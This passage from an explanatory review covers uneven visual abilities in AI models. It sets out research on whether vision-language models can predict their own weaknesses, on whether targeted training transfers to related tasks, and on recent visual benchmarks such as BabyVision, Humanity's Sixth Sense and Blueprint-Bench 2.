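In this model, adding known points never raises the error on any task. A new point in the middle of every gap turns gaps of 2 and 8 into gaps of 1 and 4, which halves the mean error to 0.57. But 80% of tasks still fall in the longer gaps, where the peak error is still four times as high as in the shorter ones, so more data makes the system better everywhere without making it more even. Targeted data reduces the error more. In the original example, one new point in the middle of a long gap reduces the mean error 16 times as much as one in the middle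 of a short gap.

In real systems, a larger model sometimes does worse in a category than a smaller one of the same family, which cannot happen in Gans's model. The inspection paradox also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. That assumption fails for a library with mostly Latin pages, which would seldom encounter a gap.

Gans (2026) argues more generally, in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, that an organisation's losses exceed those on a benchmark exactly when the tasks it most often gives the system are the ones the system handles worst. Gans therefore recommends that providers report performance by category.

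### Learning from nearby tasks

Users do not see $\sigma^2(x)$, so they have to try tasks and check the answers. Gans considers a user who assumes that similar tasks are about equally reliable and always tests the task they are least sure about. After enough checks, the user's largest remaining uncertainty is bounded by a quantity proportional to $\gamma_t / t$, where $t$ is the number of checks and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ checks could provide. If tasks differ in only a few ways, $\gamma_t$ grows slowly and the uncertainty soon becomes small, but the bound falls much more slowly if they differ in many ways.

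Gans's result is an upper bound on uncertainty, so it guarantees a minimum rate of learning. Gans calls this a speed limit on learning, but it does not rule out users learning faster.

Relying on a system only where it has proved reliable can also keep users from discovering improvements elsewhere. Someone who stopped using models to read clocks after trying GPT-5.2 High would not find out how much better GPT-5.4 High reads them.

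Predicting a model's performance from its results on similar tasks also requires that the tasks a user considers similar are similar for the model. A person would consider reading a ruler similar to reading a dial, but training a small Qwen model on dials did not improve its reading of linear scales.

Other systems' results can also help predict where a system will be weak, unless each system's gaps are random. If developers train on much the same web data, many of the gaps should coincide.

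### Asking models to forecast their accuracy

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, November 2026) tests whether models share weaknesses and whether they can predict their own. It covers 6 proprietary models and 27 open VLMs with 2 to 31 billion parameters. All the models answered the same 12,855 questions from 19 existing benchmarks, covering 13 kinds of visual task such as counting, reading text and judging depth.

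Before a model answered any of these questions, the researchers described one kind of task to it in a sentence and showed it two examples with their images. They then asked how many of 100 new questions it would answer correctly, and averaged its forecasts over three wordings of the prompt. They scored the forecasts on 11 of the 13 kinds of task, because the other two did not rank the models reliably. The main results cover 26 models and exclude one open model that often did not answer in the required format.

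Most open models were overconfident. On average, they forecast 84% accuracy and reached 72%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were underconfident, by 12 and 18 points. GPT-6.1 Terra forecast 86% overall and scored 87%, but its errors on individual categories had cancelled out. Its lowest forecast was for finding small objects in large images, where it scored 94%, one of its best results.

Kim and Moon then compared seven kinds in pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a larger difference in accuracy. The table shows how often each method picked the kind on which an open model was actually less accurate:

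| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the other open models | 94% |
| The model's own forecasts | 52% |
| Asking the model directly which kind it would do better on | 42% |
| Guessing | 50% |

None of the 26 models' forecasts did as well as the other models' average. The 52% figure depends somewhat on the examples in the prompt, since four other sets gave 58% to 68%. The direct answers partly reflect the order in which the prompt listed the kinds, since 67% of them named whichever came first.

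The models also forecast the effects of image conditions poorly. Of the 27 open models, 22 forecast nearly the same accuracy for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three, and all 27 underestimated the drop. For blurred images, most forecast too large a drop, often to zero accuracy, although guessing would score well above that on multiple-choice questions. For nearly every model, the average drop of the other models was a better predictor than the model's own forecast.

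### Shared and particular weaknesses

To measure how much of the unevenness is common to all models, Kim and Moon split each open model's accuracy into parts:

$$a_{mk} = \mu + \ell_m + h_k + r_{mk}$$

Here $a_{mk}$ is the accuracy of model $m$ on kind $k$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $\ell_m$ is how far the model is above or below that average, $h_k$ is how much easier or harder the kind is for all models, and $r_{mk}$ is the remainder. Shared difficulty ($h_k$) accounted for 44% of the variation, the models' overall levels ($\ell_m$) for 36%, and the remainder ($r_{mk}$) for 20%. If we leave out the differences in overall level, about 69% of the unevenness is shared across models.

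The remainder has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, compared with the 1.6 points that chance alone would produce, so it is not just noise. Under item response theory with a single ability, all of it would count as chance.

Some of the shared difficulty may come from the test format. Average scores are highest for questions about spatial relations, relative depth and 3D distance, and all the published examples of these have only two answer options. A model would get about half of such questions right by guessing.

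Other models are also a less reliable guide to a model that differs from them. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the open models' average correctly identified the harder kind in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for Haiku's own forecasts. For Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched on, the other models' average was right only 51% of the time, because reasoning had changed the model's profile. For example, its accuracy on visual mathematics rose from 78% to 90%.

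A good forecast may reflect only what is hard for every model. To test for knowledge of a model's particular weaknesses, Kim and Moon used a partial correlation. Let $y_k$ be a model's accuracy on kind $k$, $p_k$ its forecast and $R_k$ the other models' average accuracy. They fitted two straight lines across the 11 kinds:

$$y_k = \alpha + \beta R_k + e_k, \qquad p_k = \alpha' + \beta' R_k + d_k$$

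The residual $e_k$ is positive where the model does better than the other models' results suggest, and $d_k$ is positive where its forecast is higher than they suggest. The partial correlation is the correlation between $e_k$ and $d_k$. It is zero for a forecast that only follows shared difficulty. Three of the 11 kinds for GLM-4.6V-Flash, an open model, show how it works:

| Kind | Accuracy | Residual $e_k$ | Forecast | Residual $d_k$ |
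|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding small objects | 76% | +8 | 82% | −4 |
| Reading text | 81% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Visual mathematics | 52% | −5 | 82% | −6 |

The residuals have the same sign for text and mathematics but opposite signs for small objects. Across all 11 kinds, the partial correlation is +0.33.

The average over the 26 open models was +0.12 (95% interval −0.03 to +0.28), and it was between +0.02 and +0.05 with the other sets of examples. The forecasts therefore contained little or no information about weaknesses particular to a model.

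### Training models on their own results

Showing a model some of its past answers helped it estimate how well it performs overall. When the prompt included 15 answers per category, each marked correct or incorrect, the average forecasting error fell from 22 to 12 points. Without the marks, the error fell only to 19.

Kim and Moon also fine-tuned three models to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on types of task left out of this training. As a control, they trained each model on another model's accuracy instead.

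| | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate before training | +15.6 | +12.8 | +14.8 |
| After training on its own results | +2.3 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| After training on another model's results | −7.5 | −9.1 | +7.6 |
| Harder kind picked, own results | 53% | 48% | 68% |
| Harder kind picked, another model's results | 61% | 63% | 52% |

After training on its own results, each model predicted its overall performance almost correctly, even for unfamiliar categories, but did not learn which categories were hard for it. The average of the other models' results identified the harder category in 94% to 96% of the same pairs, and two of the three models did better after training on another model's results than on their own.

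GLM-4.6V-Flash is an apparent exception, with a partial correlation that rose from about zero to +0.36. This improvement cannot have come from the model learning about its own weaknesses, because training it on the results of Gemma-4-26B-A4B, whose strengths and weaknesses tend to be the opposite of its own, raised the correlation to +0.40.

### The probability of a model's own answers

A more useful signal appeared once the models began answering. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. For a reply of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, Kim and Moon calculated

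$$c = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

and averaged $c$ over five questions of each kind. This requires no correct answers, only questions.

The partial correlation between this average and accuracy was +0.26, compared with +0.12 for the forecasts. It was positive for 23 of the 26 open models, and rose to +0.36 when the researchers used all the questions. It was −0.01 when they used other models' probabilities on the same questions, so the signal is specific to the model. When they asked models to state their confidence after each answer, the correlation was only +0.13.

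Answer probabilities do help predict a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, but only slightly. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in them. If these strengths and weaknesses have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, knowing the answer probabilities would reduce the uncertainty only to about 6.3 points. The evidence that answer probabilities predict better than forecasts is weaker than the evidence that they predict at all, since they beat the forecasts for only 17 of the 26 models.

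The models' forecasts were correspondingly little help with a practical decision. Kim and Moon simulated passing the questions from a model's weakest kinds to a stronger system, and scored each way of ranking the kinds on a scale where a random order gets 0 and the best possible order gets 1. Ranking by the models' forecasts scored 0.02, ranking by answer probabilities from five questions per kind scored 0.11, and ranking by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

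Among proprietary models, only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra provided token probabilities, so users cannot apply the method to most proprietary models. With five questions per kind, the partial correlation was +0.46 for GPT-6 Luna and +0.16 for GPT-6.1 Terra.

### What has to be measured

A user can predict a model's broad weaknesses fairly well by looking up how similar models perform. The weaknesses particular to one model require tests with known answers, but a few such tests become much more useful in combination with other models' results. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of three ways to estimate an open model's accuracy on a kind of task:

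| Marked questions per kind | Model's forecast after seeing them | Share it got right | That share combined with other models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 16.3 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 5.8 |

The combined estimate relies more on the other models when there are fewer marked questions. Confirming a particular weakness of typical size takes many more marked questions. At about 75% accuracy, a user would need around 200 questions of one kind before a 6.5-point difference was twice the standard error.

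Kim and Moon's categories are broad, and performance on narrower ones can vary more between models. For most scripts in GlotOCR Bench, every system failed, so a similar system would probably fail on them too. But dots.ocr's success with Thaana would have misled a user about Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which cannot read that script.

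## Whether training on missing cases spreads to related ones

A developer who finds a weak category, such as Thaana script or ammeters, can train the model on more examples of it. Checking whether related categories also improve directly tests the two hypotheses about uneven profiles. If only Thaana improves, the training has filled one gap. Improvement in related scripts that weren't among the added examples would mean the model has learned something more general.

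### Measuring the spread

To run this test, a researcher trains a model on some categories, leaves others out, and compares the gains on new images of both:

$$r = \frac{\text{gain on held-out categories}}{\text{gain on trained categories}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the skill carried over fully to related cases, and a ratio near 0 means that only the trained cases improved. A negative ratio means that the training made the model worse at related cases. The small Qwen model trained on dials got slightly worse at linear scales, with an $r$ of about −0.1.

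A high ratio can also arise because extra training teaches the answer format or corrects a bias, such as favouring one answer letter, which would raise scores in every category. Training a control model on unrelated questions in the same format would show how much of the spread comes from these effects. The ratio is uninformative if the trained category itself does not improve, as when CLIP models failed to learn left and right from captions that stated them.

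### Training on one perceptual task at a time

Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues ran a broad version of this experiment in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (CVPR 2026). They took 13 tasks from BLINK, including counting, jigsaws and judging which of two points is closer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on one task at a time and tested each resulting model on all 13. They did this for the 3, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions, with four random seeds each.

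Because a gain of two points means more at 95% than at 40%, they divided each change by the room left for improvement, a measure they call the Perfection Gap Factor (PGF):

$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } j \text{ after training on } i - \text{accuracy on } j \text{ before}}{\text{ceiling for } j - \text{accuracy on } j \text{ before}}$$

With a ceiling of 95%, a rise from 90% to 93% gives a PGF of 0.60, while a rise from 40% to 50% gives 0.18. The paper's third example, a drop from 98% to 97% with a ceiling of 99%, should give −1. The paper prints −0.50, which would be correct for the 100% ceiling used in its experiments. The PGF cannot exceed 1 but can fall far below −1, so a few more wrong answers on a task with near-perfect accuracy can outweigh many gains.

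To score how much a task helps the others, the researchers multiply its average positive PGF by a factor for breadth:

$$\Delta^{+} = \left(1 - e^{-p/N}\right) \times \bar{\mu}^{+}$$

Here $p$ is how many of the $N$ target tasks improved. The factor is 0.63 if all of them improved and 0.22 if a quarter did.

Training on low-level tasks, such as judging depth or comparing the brightness of surfaces, helped other tasks most on average. These low-level tasks also gained most from training on other tasks. Two point-matching tasks that look almost the same to a person had opposite effects. Training on semantic correspondence (finding the same part on a similar object) reliably helped other tasks at all three model sizes, while training on functional correspondence (finding the part with the same function) did more harm than average, significantly so in the two smaller models.

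Gains from training on one task spread more to others in larger models. In the 3B and 7B models, the largest groups of tasks that all helped each other had three or four members. In the 32B model, one group had nine, including counting, jigsaws, depth and art style. Harmful effects showed no clear trend with size. The 32B model had a group of four tasks that all harmed each other, including semantic correspondence.

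If each task relied on a separate skill, the group of nine could not have formed, so this result counts against the pure local-skills hypothesis. Some of the benefit may come from the shared format, because all 13 tasks are multiple-choice and Sachdeva and colleagues did not control for this. But format alone would not explain why some tasks harmed each other.

The benefit was also smaller on tasks less similar to the training tasks. On five kinds of question about videos, most PGF values for the two smaller models were within 0.1 of zero. For a model that starts at 40%, a PGF of 0.05 is a gain of 3 points.

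In a final experiment, the researchers trained the 7B model only on data from other tasks that had improved its performance on a target task. For jigsaws and object localisation, this worked better than training on the target task itself. They call the finding preliminary. Choosing training tasks by their measured effect on a target also favours tasks that happened to improve results on its particular test questions.

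### Ten Indian scripts in one model

Scripts are more alike than counting and judging depth are, so training on one script should spread to others more easily. P, Shah and Arora (2026), in *What Can Low Resource Languages Learn From Each Other?*, studied ten Indian scripts with a model that recognises single words. It has an image encoder and a decoder that outputs characters, but is much simpler than a VLM.

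They started from a model trained on English and gave each language about 10,000 real and 240,000 synthetic images. One set of models, the specialists, learned one language each. For the combined model, they averaged the parameters of the $L$ specialists,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{English}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(\theta_\ell - \theta_{\text{English}}) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\theta_\ell$$

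and then trained the result on all the languages together. The table shows the share of words that each approach read without error:

| Training | Printed words | Roadside photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 96.05% | 85.61% |
| English model, then all languages together | 97.30% | 86.12% |
| Averaged specialists, then all languages together | 97.40% | 87.47% |
| Specialists with far more data | 97.50% | 87.84% |

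The combined model beat the specialists by 1.35 and 1.86 points, which the paper rounds to about 2%. It nearly matched specialists trained on roughly ten times as many real images.

The gain spread across scripts, not only among languages that share one, such as Hindi and Marathi, which both use Devanagari. Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu each have a script that no other language in the tests uses, and all seven improved on both tests.

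Mixing languages can also reduce accuracy. Joint training without the averaging step lowered accuracy on roadside photographs by 3.2 points for Hindi and 3.6 for Marathi. When the step was included, joint training gave higher accuracy in both languages than the specialist models.

P and colleagues also found that the specialists' early layers produce very similar vectors, while their later layers produce different ones. They conclude that each specialist relearns the same strokes and curves. But all the specialists began as the same English model, so their early layers may instead have changed little.

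Every script in the study had 250,000 training images of its own, so the results show that training on one script helps a model learn more from examples of another. They do not show that a model can read a script it was never trained on. Every system failed completely on most scripts in GlotOCR Bench, which suggests that current models cannot do this.

### Adding rare objects without changing the model

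Since fine-tuning on one task can worsen performance on others, some researchers keep the model's parameters fixed and add components to it. For example, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, built a small module for objects that are rare in training data, such as bollards and strollers on a road. The module stores one vector for each object class, learned from pictures, synonyms and short descriptions. It uses these vectors to adjust the image vectors that enter the language model, and it adds the names of the three most likely objects to the prompt.

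A language model scored answers about driving scenes from 1 to 100 by their similarity to reference answers. The module raised the score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 46.5 to 72.8 and that of the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 67.9 to 75.4. For LLaVA, adjusting the image vectors alone gave 70.2, and adding the names alone gave 55.8.

LLaVA's score on traffic cones, a more frequent category in these data, rose by 30 points, about as much as on the rarest categories. Better recognition of rare things therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement. Because the module was trained on 10,727 questions and answers from the same collection, it may also have taught the model to phrase answers like the references.

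The method is designed to fill gaps one class at a time, so an object without a stored vector gets no direct help. The researchers leave extending the method to an open-ended range of objects for future work.

### BabyVision

The remedies so far concern single categories or small groups. *BabyVision*, a benchmark released by Chen, Xie and colleagues in January 2026, covers a wider set of basic visual skills. Its 388 questions draw on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. They span 22 subtypes in four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines, understanding three-dimensional structures and recognising visual patterns.

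Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On 20 questions that children also answered, Gemini scored higher than the average three-year-old but about 20 points lower than six-year-olds.

Scores varied widely, even between similar puzzles. Gemini scored 83.3% on one kind of line-following question and 13.2% on another, while people scored 100% and 89.5%. Subtypes averaged about 18 questions, so small differences mean little, but Gemini's gap is too large to be chance.

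The team then tested whether practice helps. They collected 1,400 similar puzzles covering all four groups and used them for reinforcement learning with Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Telling shapes apart | 12.7% | 19.4% |
| Following lines | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| Visual patterns | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| All questions | 13.1% | 17.9% |

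Because the training covered every group, it tests whether training can fill gaps, not whether the gains spread to related cases. Line-following did not improve, and on one subtype the model scored 0% both before and after training. Chen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly improves reasoning in words, and that the course of a tangled line is hard to put into words. The training method may also be a cause, since the model learns nothing from a question when all ten of its attempts fail.

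### The rise in scores during 2026

Six months later, scores were far higher. In July 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot published results for its Kimi K3 model and several competitors (Kimi, 2026). For BabyVision, it lists only scores obtained when the models could write and run Python programs to process the image. ZeroBench is a visual test designed to be very hard, and a question counts as solved if one of five attempts succeeds. PerceptionBench is Moonshot's own test of basic perception.

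| Model | BabyVision, with Python | ZeroBench, without Python | ZeroBench, with Python | PerceptionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 23% | 46% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 17% | 35% | 59.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 23% | 41% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 22% | 41% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 17% | 34% | 47.2% |

Claude Fable 5 was within four points of the adults. However, the rise from 49.7% to 90.5% is not like-for-like, because the January tests involved no such tools.

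As with the jump in ClockBench scores, the cause could be better general vision or targeted training. Python could also do some of what people do by eye. A program can find the odd cell in a grid by subtracting the cells from each other, and solve a maze by searching the open pixels for a path. These methods are useful for a clean drawing but would help much less with a photograph of tangled cables.

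The simplest check is to run the same model on the same questions with and without Python. On ZeroBench, Python roughly doubled every score. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU college-level test, it added only 1.6 to 5.3 points. The effect varies too much between tests to estimate it for BabyVision.

Scores by subtype would also help, because gains from Python should be largest on puzzles that a short program can solve, such as mazes. To distinguish the effect of targeted training from that of better general vision, researchers would need puzzle types that were unpublished when the model was trained. Moonshot's table gives only one total per model, which is not enough to answer either question.

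In the January experiment, training on 1,400 puzzles produced a gain of 4.8 points. That is far too small to explain the rise, although a large lab could train a much stronger model on thousands of times more data.

### Inferring what a picture does not show

Newer tests measure whether the progress extends to other kinds of visual judgement. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced 522 questions about images and silent videos that people can answer at a glance. One is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is why someone stops running after a bus. The team, from Scale AI and Elorian, rejected questions that a close-up of the image would answer immediately.

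People scored 93.1%, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The human score is high partly because reviewers removed every question they disagreed on. Later in October, Gemini 4 Argon led the Scale Labs leaderboard with 55.4%, a lead well within the margin of error of about four points.

Questions about people's intentions and social roles were the hardest group for 21 of the 25 models. But most failures came from misjudging something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, rather than from a lack of social or physical knowledge. Of 8,573 wrong answers, 53% were misjudgments of this kind, 41% came from failing to infer something hidden, and only 5% came from faulty reasoning.

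The overall ranking again hides large differences. GPT-6 Astra was 9 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 overall, but on questions about whether somebody or something could reach a place, it scored 22% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 27 questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 led by at least 30 points at every level of reasoning effort that both models used.

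Guo and colleagues also let four models work as agents with tools on 388 of the questions. Accuracy rose by 16.5 and 20.5 points for two Claude models, and by 4.9 and 7.5 points for two models in OpenAI's Codex. The best result was 59.3%. Tools helped most where the evidence was in the picture. Accuracy rose by 30.6 points on patterns but by 4.8 on reachability, and errors in judging depth fell only from 102 to 101. This supports the idea that tools can considerably raise scores on drawn puzzles without fixing other visual weaknesses.

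### Drawing a floor plan from photographs

On one spatial test, the gap to people has closed. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, a model looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect:

$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both the plan and the apartment}}{\text{connections in either}}$$

If the apartment and the plan each have six connections and four match, $J$ is 4/8, or 0.5. The rest of the score covers features such as the numbers of rooms and doors. On the final scale, random plans score 0 and perfect plans score 1.

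Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human score. GPT-5.5, one of the best models at the test's release, scored 0.362. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.145, lower than the older Opus 4.7, which scored 0.245.

People drew only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the tie is less precise than it looks. Plans that score 0.586 can also contain many errors. Models can keep notes between apartments, and Andon Labs reports that the best ones record typical layouts. Some of the score may therefore come from knowing how rooms usually connect. Scoring a plan of a typical apartment, drawn without the photographs, would show how much.

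Four models have scores on BabyVision and on both newer tests:

| | BabyVision, with Python | Humanity's Sixth Sense, without tools | Blueprint-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 34.5% | 0.386 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 30.0% | 0.336 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 25.5% | 0.295 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 23.5% | 0.145 |
| People | 94.1% | 93.1% | 0.586 |

The models rank in the same order on all three tests, which suggests that no single developer raised its BabyVision score purely by practising the puzzles, since its model should then rank higher there than elsewhere. All the developers could have practised to a similar extent, though, which would leave the order unchanged. The gaps between the models and people are harder to reconcile with a broad improvement in vision. All four models scored within 13 points of people on BabyVision but trailed them by almost 60 points or more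 on Humanity's Sixth Sense. The largest gain from tools on that test, 20.5 points, would close only about a third of the gap.
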